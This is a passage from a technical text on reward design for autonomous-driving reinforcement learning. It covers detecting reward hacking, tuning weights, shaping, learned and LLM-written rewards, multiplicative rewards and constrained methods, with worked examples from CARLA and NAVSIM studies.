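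Designers can close some of these gaps before training starts. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a benchmark that compares a planned path with up to three paths rated by people. The benchmark checks the position only at three and five seconds, so a policy could stray between those times. It also counts only the best match, so a policy could learn to aim for the easiest path. The training reward instead checks the position at every second from one to five and combines all the rated paths with fixed weights. The paper still reports the original benchmark score, which keeps its results comparable with other work.

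### Detecting reward hacking during training

The total return is a poor warning sign of reward hacking because it rises whether the policy is exploiting the reward or learning to drive. Logging each reward term separately gives more information. For example, if the speed term accounts for all of the increase while the waypoint reward stays flat, the car may be driving in circles.

However, separate logs would not have exposed the green-light problem, because a car that stands through the whole light cycle has an average speed reward of 0.86 in the illustration above, which looks like good driving. Its route completion would have revealed the problem immediately. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging measures of task performance apart from the training reward, and treats a rising reward without a matching improvement in those measures as the sign of a loophole.

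These measures should not share code with the reward. In Tartu's simulator, a count of cars crossing the red line would have missed every car that drove round it, just as the penalty did. CARLA exposed the problem because it detects violations differently. A second simulator is therefore useful even for a policy that will never be used there, although every difference in rules then has to be sorted out by hand.

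Pass/fail measures can hide a gradual decline, as the comfort threshold in NAVSIM did. Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting the continuous quantities behind such scores, measuring both the planned motion and the car's final motion, and testing whether an improvement holds with a different controller.

Finding the cause of a failure can require watching recordings of the drives. The benchmark's statistics did not distinguish between the 110 red-light violations in the Tartu study, and only the recordings showed which came from the detours and which from the mismatched rule. Some high-scoring drives are also worth watching, because a drive that exploits the reward may not be counted as a failure. Those with a high return and low route completion are likely to be the most informative.

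*Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests ways to locate the fault when a policy behaves strangely. If the policy does something physically impossible and a simple scripted driver can do it too, the simulator has a bug. If the policy seems to ignore its instructions, the simulator may not be carrying out the actions that the policy chose. Rewriting the reward is worthwhile only after ruling out such errors.

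These checks need repeating whenever the model grows. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* trained models of different sizes on nine faulty rewards and found that in some cases behaviour abruptly worsened beyond a certain size. Sisask and colleagues hope that longer training and larger models will bring their policy closer to real traffic. That may well reduce its collisions, but a more capable policy could also become better at getting round the red line.

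## How the weights are chosen

Most designers choose reward weights by trial and error, which is also how they usually repair a faulty reward. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight had used this method. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a policy, watched it drive, adjusted the weights or terms, and repeated the process until satisfied with the driving.

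Braoui and colleagues chose their weights by what they call "empirical fine-tuning", settling on a reward of 2 for obeying a traffic rule, a penalty of 10 for unsafe behaviour and a penalty of 50 for a collision. They also had a problem unrelated to the weights. Their first red-light term penalised a car that failed to brake within a fixed distance of the light. The car stopped too early when that distance was long, but when it was short the car escaped the penalty and learned to break the rule. They replaced the term with an invisible stationary vehicle at the stop line, so the ordinary car-following terms make the car stop.

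Many rewards have too many constants for a thorough search. Surmann and colleagues list at least 18 for one policy, and trying every combination of three values for each would take 387 million training runs. Some designers reuse earlier values instead. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) keeps the penalties of 0.75 that Cornelisse and colleagues set for collisions and for leaving the road, but adds another reward term and gives the policy different actions to choose from.

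Knox and colleagues object that the reward defines the problem, so a designer should not adjust it to suit one solution. They also warn that the weights may overfit to short training runs if the designer tunes them there and then trains the final policy for much longer. Under the example reward, a collision penalty of 1,000 might look worse than 20 in a short run because the cars freeze, yet give safer driving in a long one. The weights may also suit only the scenes used for tuning. A lane weight of 0.2 causes no trouble on an empty road but leaves the car stuck behind the first parked vehicle. If a team tunes the reward with its own new algorithm, any comparison with older algorithms under that reward favours the new one.

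They accept trial and error in two cases. A designer may use it to tune a shaping reward kept separate from the true reward. A designer may also revise the reward if watching a policy changes their mind about what good driving is, but only to match their new view.

### A more orderly search

A designer can start by putting the terms on a common scale, dividing each by its value in ordinary good driving. For the example reward, those values are a speed of 10 m/s, an offset of 0.25 m and a (j/2)² of 0.5. The weights then become 0.1 for speed and 0.005 each for offset and jerk. Lane keeping and comfort therefore count equally, each a twentieth as much as speed, which is hard to see from their original weights of 0.02 and 0.01.

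The next step is to decide which trade-offs the reward must get right and work out the weights they allow. In the original units, the lane weight must be below about 0.165 for the parked-car example and below about 0.1 for the example of changing lanes to pass a car travelling at 8 m/s.

Suppose the designer also wants the car to brake hard whenever the risk of a crash exceeds 1%. With a collision penalty of 20, a crash lowers the return by 29, so braking at a 1% risk is worthwhile only if it lowers the return by less than 0.29. The emergency stop described earlier lowers it by 8. The jerk weight would have to fall from 0.01 to about 0.00036, which would leave almost no incentive for a smooth ride. Raising the collision penalty to 1,000 works better. A crash then lowers the return by 1,009, and hard braking is worthwhile at any risk above 0.8% without changing the jerk weight. Like the preference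 and indifference tests, these calculations can be done without training a policy.

The designer can then use training runs to choose the values that cannot be calculated in advance. They vary one weight at a time and repeat each setting with several *random seeds* (the numbers that start the simulator's and the algorithm's random choices), because two runs with the same weights can produce quite different policies. Testing two alternative values for each of 18 constants, plus the original setting, takes 185 runs with five seeds per setting.

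Designers cannot compare weight settings by their returns, because changing a weight changes the return even when the driving is identical. They need separate measures, such as collisions per kilometre, route completion and harsh braking, and test scenes that were not used for tuning. Small differences between settings are weak evidence that one is better. If a policy completes about 90 of 100 test drives, the standard error of its completion rate is three percentage points, before allowing for differences between seeds.

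*Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) reports a sweep of reward weights for a car that has to recover from a skid and avoid an obstacle. The standard weights are 0.8 for safety, 0.2 for progress and 0.2 for auxiliary terms that help stabilise the car. Raising the safety weight to 1.2 lowered the success rate, as did halving the progress weight. Halving the auxiliary weight lowered it the most. Only the ratios between weights matter, so raising the safety weight from 0.8 to 1.2 ranks policies the same way as cutting both other weights by a third.

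Such effects can be large. In the test by Distelzweig and colleagues described earlier, setting the comfort weight to zero raised comfort violations about eightfold. Adding or removing a term can matter just as much. *MindDrive* (2025) tested penalties for collisions, running red lights, running stop signs and leaving the route, and found that the stop-sign penalty markedly improved overall performance.

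Varying one weight at a time misses interactions between weights, like the one between the jerk weight and the collision penalty above. It also cannot reveal that the reward is missing a term. *DriveMind* (2025) describes a baseline with weights of 0.5 for each of two acceleration penalties and 5 for collisions, and attributes the baseline's overcautious driving to the large safety penalty. But none of the three weighted terms rewards progress, which could make the policy overcautious whatever the collision weight.

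### Penalties that grow during training

Knox and colleagues propose raising the collision penalty gradually so that an untrained car does not learn to stand still. The change is temporary, and the final policy trains on the true reward, so the goal stays the same.

Designers can raise the collision penalty as the policy improves, for example by keeping it at half the level where driving and parking score the same. Under the example reward, that would be 90 for a policy that crashes every 2 km and 900 for one that crashes every 20 km. If the policy stops improving before the penalty reaches its true value, the true reward still favours leaving the car parked.

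Saleem and Kim (2026) use a much broader schedule in *CORAL*, changing five weights over five stages of training in CARLA while also lengthening the routes. The last column of the table gives the resulting reward per step for a car that stands still, perfectly positioned on its route, once the idling penalty has reached its maximum.

| Route length | Progress | Route following | Target speed | Smoothness | Traffic rules | Standing still |
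|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.80 |
| 20–40 m | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 40–70 m | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| 70–100 m | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| 100–150 m | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.00 | +0.25 |

In the last two stages, a stationary car earns more for its good position than it loses for idling. This probably did little harm, since a step of good driving on a straight road earns about 2.6 in the final stage, and training ends an episode when the car is stuck for 6.5 seconds. But each stage uses a new reward, so a later reward may fail a check that the first one passes.

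The collision penalty stays at 60 throughout training, while the bonus for reaching the goal grows from about 75 to well over 1,000. A crash therefore matters less and less relative to reaching the goal, which is the reverse of what Knox and colleagues propose. The experiment had no other vehicles or pedestrians to hit, so it mainly tested route following.

The schedule worked for that purpose. The finished policy reached its goal in 99% of drives in the training town and in 68% to 98% in seven other towns. In a separate test in the training town, a version without the changing weights or lengthening routes succeeded in 55% of drives. Removing only one of them also lowered the success rate.

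The policy did worse at red lights, even though the weight on traffic rules rose to 1.00. After training, it ran 347 of the 986 red lights it met. The arrival bonus, which is 1,300 on a 125 m route in the final stage, helps explain this. For a car eight seconds from the goal, a five-second wait lowers the bonus's discounted value from about 260 to 95. The penalty for running the light is only 8, so stopping gives a higher return only if the rewards for a correct stop make up the difference.

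Saleem and Kim move to the next stage after a fixed number of steps. This keeps the runs comparable, but the timing does not depend on how well the policy drives. They describe an earlier method, CuRLA, that adds a collision penalty partway through training. Their adaptation of CuRLA reached the goal in only 10% of drives on the longest routes. But it used camera images and had no reward for following the planned route, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the penalty's timing.

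### Potential-based shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to add shaping rewards permanently without changing which policies are best. The designer gives every situation a score called its *potential*, written Φ, and adds to each step

shaping reward = γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(present situation)

For the 1 km trip, the potential could be −0.1 times the number of metres left to drive, so it rises from −100 at the start to 0 at the destination.

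Without discounting, γ is 1 and the shaping reward is simply the change in potential. Over a whole drive, the intermediate potentials cancel:

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φₙ − Φₙ₋₁) = Φₙ − Φ₀

If the car returns to where it began, Φₙ equals Φ₀ and the total is zero. For example, if a car misses its exit from a roundabout with a 60 m circumference, it has 60 m further to go and loses 6, then regains the 6 by driving round to the exit again. By contrast, the example reward's own terms add 5.4 for every lap.

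With discounting, the shaping rewards for a drive of n steps add up to γⁿΦₙ − Φ₀. The designer sets the potential to zero when an episode ends, which leaves −Φ₀. Every drive from the same starting point receives this amount, so the shaping cannot change which drive has the higher return.

Under this rule, in the undiscounted case, a car that crashes halfway receives 50 for its progress and another 50 when the potential jumps from −50 to zero. A designer might well remove the second 50 as a bug, but the shaping would then become an ordinary progress reward, giving 50 for a crash halfway and 100 for a completed trip. A time limit does not really end the drive, so the potential keeps its usual value there if the code also adds the critic's estimate.

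Shaping helps because it gives feedback sooner. At 500 m from the destination and with a discount factor of 0.99, the car receives a reward of 0.599 for a step that brings it 1 m closer and 0.5 for standing still. The policy can learn from this difference long before it first completes a trip.

A lane term can take the same form, with a potential of −0.2 times the offset in metres. A car that pulls out 1.5 m to pass a parked vehicle then loses about 0.3 and gets it back on returning to the centre. Because the total is exactly zero, no weight on this term can make waiting behind the vehicle the better choice. However, the term also gives no lasting reason to stay centred. A term for anything the designer wants for its own sake, such as a smooth ride or keeping right where the law requires it, belongs in the true reward.

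The guarantee covers the best possible policy but not the policy that limited training will find. For example, a potential based on straight-line distance can still lead an untrained car into a dead end. Shaping also does not help to choose the weights of the true reward.

### Prices in money

If every term is in dollars, the terms need no further weights. For deaths, US government agencies use the *value of a statistical life*, which they derive from what people will pay to reduce a small risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the value is $14.2 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps up to date, currently gives this figure for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016)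 also explains how to value preventing injuries on a comparable scale.

An hour of steady driving earns 3,240 under the example reward. If that hour is worth $20, as assumed earlier, one dollar equals a reward of 162. Suppose one crash in 1,000 kills someone. Deaths alone then cost an average of $14,200 per crash, which gives a penalty of 2.3 million and a break-even distance of about 25,600 km. If one crash in 100 is fatal, the distance is ten times as long.

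The method therefore needs good data on how often crashes of each kind kill or injure people, because any error in those data directly affects the penalty. By comparison, the official value of a life has risen by only 22% since 2020. Some outcomes also have no obvious price. Knox and colleagues give the example of a passenger frightened because the car brakes late, even though it stops safely. They also point out that breaking the law can lead to fines, lost time and costs for other people, which are hard to express in one unit. Putting a price on the passenger's time also does not determine how much risk a pedestrian should bear to save that time.

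### Rewards learned from human driving

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward that would explain recorded driving. In its traditional form, the designer still chooses the reward terms and the algorithm estimates only their weights, so it cannot add a comfort term if the designer left one out.

Newer versions let a neural network represent the whole reward. Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, train a second network, the *discriminator*, to tell recorded driving from simulated driving. It outputs D, the estimated probability that an action came from the recordings, and the policy receives

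reward = log D − log(1 − D)

If the discriminator cannot distinguish whether an action is simulated, D is 0.5 and the reward is 0. If D is 0.1, the reward is −2.2. Because the discriminator usually recognises simulated driving, most rewards are negative, and the cars often learn to end their episodes quickly by crashing or leaving the road. The hand-written reward that scored crashing into a stopped lorry higher than waiting had the same fault.

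An earlier remedy was to add 5 to every reward. But rewards fall as the discriminator improves, so the same constant gives the policy less incentive to keep an episode going. When the discriminator's output D is 0.1, the reward plus 5 is 2.8, and when D is 0.01, it is 0.4. Konstantinidis and colleagues therefore adjust the constant throughout training to keep the average reward at a chosen target. The target is also set by hand, and it determines how strongly the policy avoids ending an episode.

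Chang and colleagues keep the usual reward terms for goals, collisions and leaving the road, and add a term for human-like driving. A model trained on recorded traffic estimates how probable each action would be for a human driver, and the reward includes the logarithm of that probability. They also penalise the policy when its probabilities differ from the model's. On recorded Waymo scenes, the distance between simulated and recorded paths fell from 12.7 m with plain PPO to 4.1 m, and an overall realism score rose from 0.710 to 0.741. With the model guiding the policy, removing the goal reward did not harm performance.

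Such methods need large amounts of recorded traffic, and they copy the recorded drivers' habits. If most of those drivers speed, speeding counts as human-like and receives a good reward. Recordings also contain few crashes, so they provide little evidence about how bad a crash is. In Chang and colleagues' system, the collision penalty remains a separate number, as does the weight of the human-likeness term.

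### Rewards learned from comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two drives they prefer than to give each a score. A common model assumes that

probability of choosing drive A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(return of B − return of A))

and fits the reward so that these probabilities match people's choices. If A's return is higher by 1, the model expects 73% of people to choose it.

Comparisons are a poor way to set the collision penalty. If everyone prefers waiting to crashing, the answers show that a crash is worse but not how much worse. To measure the difference, the designer has to ask about risks, as in the indifference test.

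People can also use comparisons to check a hand-written reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward's ranking of drives matches a person's, and warns that the measure can mislead if the person's stated preferences differ from what they really want. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, used such a measure to discard unpromising rewards before training in a racing game. It predicted the results clearly better than chance only with about 100 comparisons, but their main runs collected at most 40. Ten people who knew the game agreed with each other on 79% of pairs.

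### Experts and computer-proposed test scenes

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a hand-written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, not as a full definition of it. A designer picks weights that work in the scenes that come to mind, so other weights that work equally well in those scenes could also match what the designer wants. The two sets of weights may favor different driving in a new scene.

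In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) present a program that chooses test scenes. They assume that a designer is more likely to pick weights that produce good driving in the scenes seen so far. The program uses the designer's choices to estimate which true rewards are plausible, then proposes the scene expected to narrow them down most. The designer revises the weights for that scene, and the cycle repeats.

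In a study by He and Dragan, fourteen robotics experts designed rewards for a simple task in which a car had to merge into the leftmost lane among other vehicles and traffic cones. The reward had six terms, covering speed, control effort, lane position, other vehicles, obstacles and the edge of the road. After ten minutes of practice, the experts worked through four rounds, using scenes proposed by the program, scenes with the most nearby traffic and cones, or random scenes. The study counted seven kinds of violation, including collisions, leaving the track and stopping, which the reward had no term for. Rewards designed with the program's scenes led to the fewest violations.

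These scenes were also not obvious choices for an engineer. In one, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles. In several others, the car narrowly avoided a collision without breaking any of the seven rules, so a search for violations would have missed them. The crowded scenes tended to repeat problems that the experts had already solved.

The study was small, and all the experts came from the researchers' own university. The method needs a simulator, a large set of realistic scenes and the designer's time. The weights can still be wrong in real road situations that the set lacks. The test car planned its path directly from the reward. Training a new policy instead for every plausible reward and candidate scene would take far too much computation, and He and Dragan leave that problem open.

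### Rewards written by language models

Language models can automate trial and error. In Ma and colleagues' system, the user describes the wanted behaviour in a sentence, and GPT-4o writes several reward functions as code, including the weights. The system trains a policy on each of the most promising functions. A second model, which can process video, compares the policies in pairs and picks the best. A person then comments on that policy's driving, and the language model revises the reward.

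The task was to win races in *Gran Turismo 7* while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. The researchers compared the results with GT Sophy, an agent that outraces top human players using a reward that experts had refined over a long period. They repeated the whole process ten times for each version of the system.

| Version | Met the limits on contact and leaving the track | Beat GT Sophy's average placing |
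|---|---|---|
| Ten rewards per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Ten rewards per round, model comments only | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Human comments made the greatest difference to whether the cars raced fairly. Four rounds of comments take little work compared with tuning a reward by hand, but the process needs considerable computation. If training time is proportional to training length, the 20 trial policies in one run took about 40 days of machine time. The process also has the same risks as manual tuning. All the experiments used one car on one track, and the final policies trained five times as long as those used to choose the reward.

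The language model was better at choosing terms than weights. When Ma and colleagues readjusted the weights of the generated rewards to match one whose policy had beaten GT Sophy, nearly all of them became almost identical to it. The rewards had therefore differed mainly in their weights. The researchers suggest that better weight tuning could give good results more consistently.

A wider comparison, using simulated robots rather than cars, suggests the same conclusion. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested six published methods and found diminishing returns from further rounds, probably because the language models mostly adjusted coefficients after the first attempt. Only four of the 30 design choices it tested clearly helped. First attempts can differ widely. Among eight rewards for pressing a button, one produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time and another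 produced a policy that never succeeded.

High scores did not guarantee good behaviour. Nine of 67 policies for walking or crawling earned over 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but human raters judged all nine unnatural. A robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the arm at one point with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. When a language-model system uses a score or judge to choose the winning reward, any fault in that score or judge carries over into the reward.

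Judging from video is especially unreliable when the important quantity is hard to see. For the robots that assist patients, people's ratings of task success had a correlation of only 0.36 with the benchmark score, compared with 0.78 for simple manipulation tasks. In the racing study, the video model agreed with human judges on 63% of pairs when given only video and on 74% when also given the cars' recorded motion. A driving judge would need motion data too, because jerk is barely visible on video.

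## Alternatives to the weighted sum

In a weighted sum, any term can outweigh any other if it is large enough or lasts long enough, which can make a car wait forever behind a parked one. Some designers multiply the terms instead of adding them. Others set a limit on collisions and let the training algorithm find the penalty, or rank the goals by priority. Each method spares the designer some decisions, but someone still has to decide how much risk to accept for a given saving in time.

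### Multiplying and terminating

The reward in *CaRL*, whose progress term an earlier section described, has the form

reward = progress × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

Progress is the percentage of the route that the car covers in one step. Each p is a penalty factor that equals 1 while the car follows a given rule and drops towards 0 when it does not. The table gives the factors for CARLA.

| Rule | Penalty factor | Duration |
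|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | Falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it | One step |
| Lane position (outside junctions) | Falls from 1 on the centreline to 0 on the lane marking | One step |
| Staying off pavements and oncoming lanes | 0 | One step |
| Time to collision | 0.5 if the car would hit something within a second at constant speed | 500 steps |
| Comfort | 1 − n/12, where n is how many of six comfort limits the car breaks | 500 steps |

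Serious infractions end the episode: hitting something, leaving the road, running a red light or stop sign, straying more than 30 m from the route, or standing still for more than 90 seconds. T is 1 if the car hits something or runs a red light, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a car drives at 40 km/h on a 1 km route with a 36 km/h speed limit, and breaks three of the six comfort limits. In one 0.1 s step, it covers 1.11 m, or 0.111% of the route. Its speeding factor is 0.5 and its comfort factor is 0.75, so it earns 0.111 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.042 for the step. Driving smoothly at the speed limit would earn 0.1 per step. The comfort factor stays at 0.75 for 50 seconds, so if the car slows to the speed limit during that time, it earns only 0.075 per step.

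Multiplying the progress reward by penalty factors can reduce it to zero but cannot make it negative. A stationary car earns nothing, however well centred it is, and a car that is driving badly gains nothing by ending its episode early. In the parked-car example, this makes passing better than waiting without any tuning. Waiting is worth 0. In a lane 3.5 m wide, a car 1.5 m off the centreline still earns 14% of its normal progress reward, and passing is worth about 7.8 with a discount factor of 0.99. If the car has to use the oncoming lane, it earns nothing during the pass, but the driving afterwards is still worth 7.4.

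Comfort and safety still conflict when the reward terms are multiplied. The emergency stop from the section on comfort involves a jerk of 40 m/s³, which breaks two of the CARLA limits and so reduces progress rewards by a sixth for 50 seconds. That loses about 1.7 in discounted reward, while a crash loses 11 (10 in future progress plus the penalty of 1). A policy that maximises this reward would therefore brake so abruptly only if the risk of a crash exceeded about 15%. This does little harm in CARLA, where the developers set the jerk limits at 30 m/s³, because a car can reach full braking almost as fast without breaking them, but tighter limits would make the conflict worse.

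The designer also has to choose how steeply each factor falls. Gu, Chitta and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning*, use a product to train a controller that follows a planned path on asphalt and ice. Each of their factors is exp(−βe), where e is an error, such as the distance from the path, and β is a coefficient. Multiplying two of them gives

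exp(−β₁e₁) × exp(−β₂e₂) = exp(−(β₁e₁ + β₂e₂))

Because the exponent is a weighted sum of the errors, the designer must still weigh the errors against each other, though no longer against progress in absolute terms.

### What the CaRL experiments found

*CaRL* compares its own reward with Roach's weighted sum by training PPO on 10 million samples with each. It also varies the size of the *mini-batch*, the group of samples from which PPO calculates each update. It tests the resulting policies on 36 CARLA routes of 1 to 2 km, each with between 5 and 21 staged hazards. The table shows the driving scores, averaged over five training runs.

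| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

With small mini-batches, the simpler reward did worse, presumably because it gives the policy less guidance at each step. With large ones it did much better, while the Roach policy ended up in the standstill described earlier. When each reward is used with its better mini-batch size, CaRL's reward leads by only 4 points, which the variation between training runs could explain.

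The developers suggest that the Roach policy got stuck in a *local optimum*, a behaviour that any small change makes worse, even though a very different behaviour would be better. Standing still is a local optimum because a car that starts to move before it can steer loses its rewards for position and heading. The noisy updates from small mini-batches can move a policy out of a local optimum, but larger mini-batches average out this noise.

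The Roach policy may instead have been learning slowly rather than stuck. The developers enlarged the mini-batch by collecting four times as much driving before each round of updates, but kept the total number of samples the same, so the policy received only a quarter as many updates. It had begun to accelerate by the end, and a longer run could have settled the question. Either way, training worked after this change with CaRL's reward but not with Roach's.

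Large mini-batches allow many simulators to collect data in parallel. With a mini-batch of 16,384, the final CaRL policy trained on 300 million samples in a week on one eight-GPU server. It reached a driving score of 64, compared with 31 for a similar policy trained on 10 million samples. PlanT, a planner that imitates a rule-based driver, scored 62. Roach with its original settings scored 22, but that gap does not measure the effect of the reward alone, because CaRL also had 30 times as much data, different training settings and a wider view of the road. The study includes no run of Roach's reward on 300 million samples.

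The rule-based planner PDM-Lite still did best, with 73. It reads from the simulator what hazard is coming and how it will unfold, which no real car could do. It also drives more slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h against CaRL's 16.4.

CaRL's two most common failures were missing motorway exits and being hit by cars that ran red lights. Its developers also acknowledge that they trained and tested in the same towns, covered only seven types of hazard and did not try the policy on a real car. They suspect that the reward suits PPO better than some other algorithms. PPO adds up rewards over many steps, whereas an algorithm that learns from one step at a time may need more frequent guidance.

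### Additive rewards that also work

Gigaflow is the main evidence that additive rewards can be scaled up. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained it with such a reward on a trillion samples. It scored 93.8 on nuPlan with reactive traffic, while the best CaRL model scored 93.1 with a billion samples. *CaRL* reports that the two needed similar amounts of computation because Gigaflow's simulator is much faster. The sample counts are not directly comparable, since Gigaflow counts every vehicle in the simulation separately.

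CaRL's developers had tuned that model for nuPlan. Its reward adds time to collision, comfort and compliance with the speed limit to progress, instead of multiplying progress by them. A model trained with the original product reward had scored 90.6 on half as many samples, so changing the reward explains only part of the gain. But comfort, which nuPlan scores separately, rose from 89 to 97.

In CARLA, the additive version made driving worse, because a stationary car gets the maximum score for comfort, speed and time to collision. This fault does not show up in nuPlan, where drives start at the human driver's speed, so the policy cannot avoid moving, and where other cars in replayed traffic may hit a car that stops.

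Whether a car can collect rewards while standing still may matter more than whether the reward terms are added or multiplied. Gigaflow's lane terms give a perfectly placed stationary car at most about 0.0002 per step, compared with 1 for reaching a goal. Roach, by contrast, gives a car the full reward for waiting at a red light.

### Benchmark scores as rewards

A benchmark score can serve as a ready-made reward, and the scores of nuPlan and NAVSIM have a form similar to CaRL's:

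score = product of multipliers × weighted average of the other measures

NAVSIM's original score has two multipliers, for at-fault collisions and for leaving the drivable area. They multiply a weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort, with weights of 5, 5 and 2. A path with 80% progress and full marks elsewhere scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.92. A path that fails only the comfort test scores 0.83, and one that fails only the time-to-collision test scores 0.58.

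The product ensures that no amount of progress or comfort can make up for a serious crash. The average still has the trade-offs of a weighted sum, and failing the comfort test loses as many points as giving up 40% of the progress. The benchmark's designers chose the weights to rank finished planners, not to train new ones.

Zero scores also make poor training signals. Developers often fine-tune a planner by sampling several paths for the same scene and reinforcing those that score above the group's average. If every path crashes and scores zero, the planner learns nothing from that scene, even if one path would have hit the obstacle at half the speed. Zhu and colleagues found that a score can also rise while lane keeping gets worse.

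*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) also compares several actions in the same scene, but averages the scores for all traffic rules that apply there. It adds a bonus of up to 0.05 for the share of rules satisfied. If five rules apply and each scores 1 or 0, breaking any one lowers the reward from 1.05 to 0.84, whether the rule concerns a pedestrian or an indicator. An average avoids the zero-score problem but treats all rules as equally important. The reward has no term for finishing the trip or for comfort, and relies on a penalty for departing from an expert's actions to keep the driving sensible.

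### Limits on expected collisions

A designer may find it easier to say how many collisions are acceptable than how much reward one collision should cancel. In *constrained reinforcement learning*, training looks for the policy with the highest return among those whose expected collisions stay within a limit d. As *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, researchers often solve this by turning the limit into a penalty. The policy maximises

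return − λ × (expected collisions − d)

where λ, the *multiplier*, is a number that training adjusts. The algorithm improves the policy at the current multiplier, measures its collisions, and then updates the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (measured collisions − d))

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. The multiplier rises while the policy's collisions exceed the limit and falls, but never below zero, when they are below the limit.

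For a short run, let the limit be one collision per 100 trips and η be 25. The multiplier λ starts at 20, the collision penalty in the example reward. Suppose a policy trained with multiplier λ crashes on one in every λ trips, an invented relationship that keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Round | Multiplier | Collisions per 100 trips | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5.00 | +100 |
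| 2 | 120 | 0.83 | −4.2 |
| 3 | 115.8 | 0.86 | −3.4 |
| 4 | 112.4 | 0.89 | −2.8 |
| 5 | 109.7 | 0.91 | −2.2 |

The multiplier settles at 100, where the policy crashes exactly once per 100 trips. This gives the same result as training on a weighted sum with a collision penalty of 100, but the designer did not have to find that number. If a colleague made the speed term ten times larger, the multiplier would rise to match. The limit also has a meaning outside the simulator, since each trip is 1 km and the limit is therefore one crash per 100 km. The designer still has to choose any weights among speed, lane keeping and comfort.

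The multiplier does not always settle. An exercise in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares two policies, the first with a return of 90 and a cost of 12, the second with a return of 70 and a cost of 5. Only the second meets the cost limit of 8. If these were the only policies available, training would favour the first when the multiplier was below about 2.9 and the second when it was above that. The multiplier and the policy would therefore both swing back and forth.

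The policy also breaks the limit during training, as in the first round above. This would matter on a real road, though it doesn't in a simulator.

Rare crashes are as much of a problem here as with large fixed penalties. If the limit were one crash in a million trips, each adjustment of the multiplier would need about 100 million trips, as many as in the earlier example. The method is easier to use with costs that the simulator can measure at every step. *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2026), for example, limits the car's yaw rate and how far it slides sideways, with a separate multiplier for each.

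If the collision limit is zero, the multiplier can never fall, because no policy can have fewer than zero collisions. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns groups of moving agents rather than road traffic, caps the multiplier in such cases. If collisions never stop entirely, the multiplier reaches the cap and stays there, which makes it a fixed penalty chosen by the designer.

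### Limits in every situation

A limit on the average does not control where the risks fall. A policy could have a 50% chance of crashing at an awkward junction and still meet a limit of one crash per 100 trips, if it crossed that junction only once every 50 trips and never crashed elsewhere. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a single multiplier is fundamentally unsuited to limits that must hold in every situation.

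One remedy is a network that estimates a separate multiplier for each situation. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) uses such a network when training a motion planner with PPO. Where no action can meet the limit, the multiplier would grow indefinitely, so the planner treats any value above a set threshold as infinite.

Another remedy is to check each action before the car carries it out. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a *safety layer* that replaces an unsafe action with the nearest one it predicts to be safe. Suppose the predicted danger is 0.4 + 0.3a, where a is the acceleration in m/s², and the limit is 0.5. If the policy proposes 1 m/s², the predicted danger is 0.7, so the layer reduces the acceleration to 0.33 m/s². The layer leaves braking unchanged because its predicted danger is below the limit.

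A similar filter can restrict how fast a safety margin shrinks. In an exercise in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the margin may lose at most 20% of its value per step. If a car is 0.5 m beyond its minimum following distance, it must be at least 0.4 m beyond it after the next step, so it can approach the minimum but never cross it. The critic has to learn from the action that the car carried out. Otherwise it would credit the proposed acceleration with the good result of the gentler acceleration that replaced it.

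Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues go further in separating safety from learning. In their design, the learned policy produces only *desires*, such as a target speed or a gap to aim for, and a planner that does not learn turns them into a path under hard constraints. The reward therefore no longer needs a very large collision penalty, but safety depends on the constraints and the predictions behind them. If the planner underestimates how hard the car in front can brake, training the policy further will not correct the error.

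### Priority orders

*Lexicographic* methods rank the goals instead of weighing them against each other, so that safety can take priority over comfort, as it does for a driver braking for a child. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) defines the aim as a policy that maximises the first reward and, among all policies that do so, also maximises the second, and so on. Unlike a constraint, the ranking does not require the designer to know in advance what level of safety is attainable.

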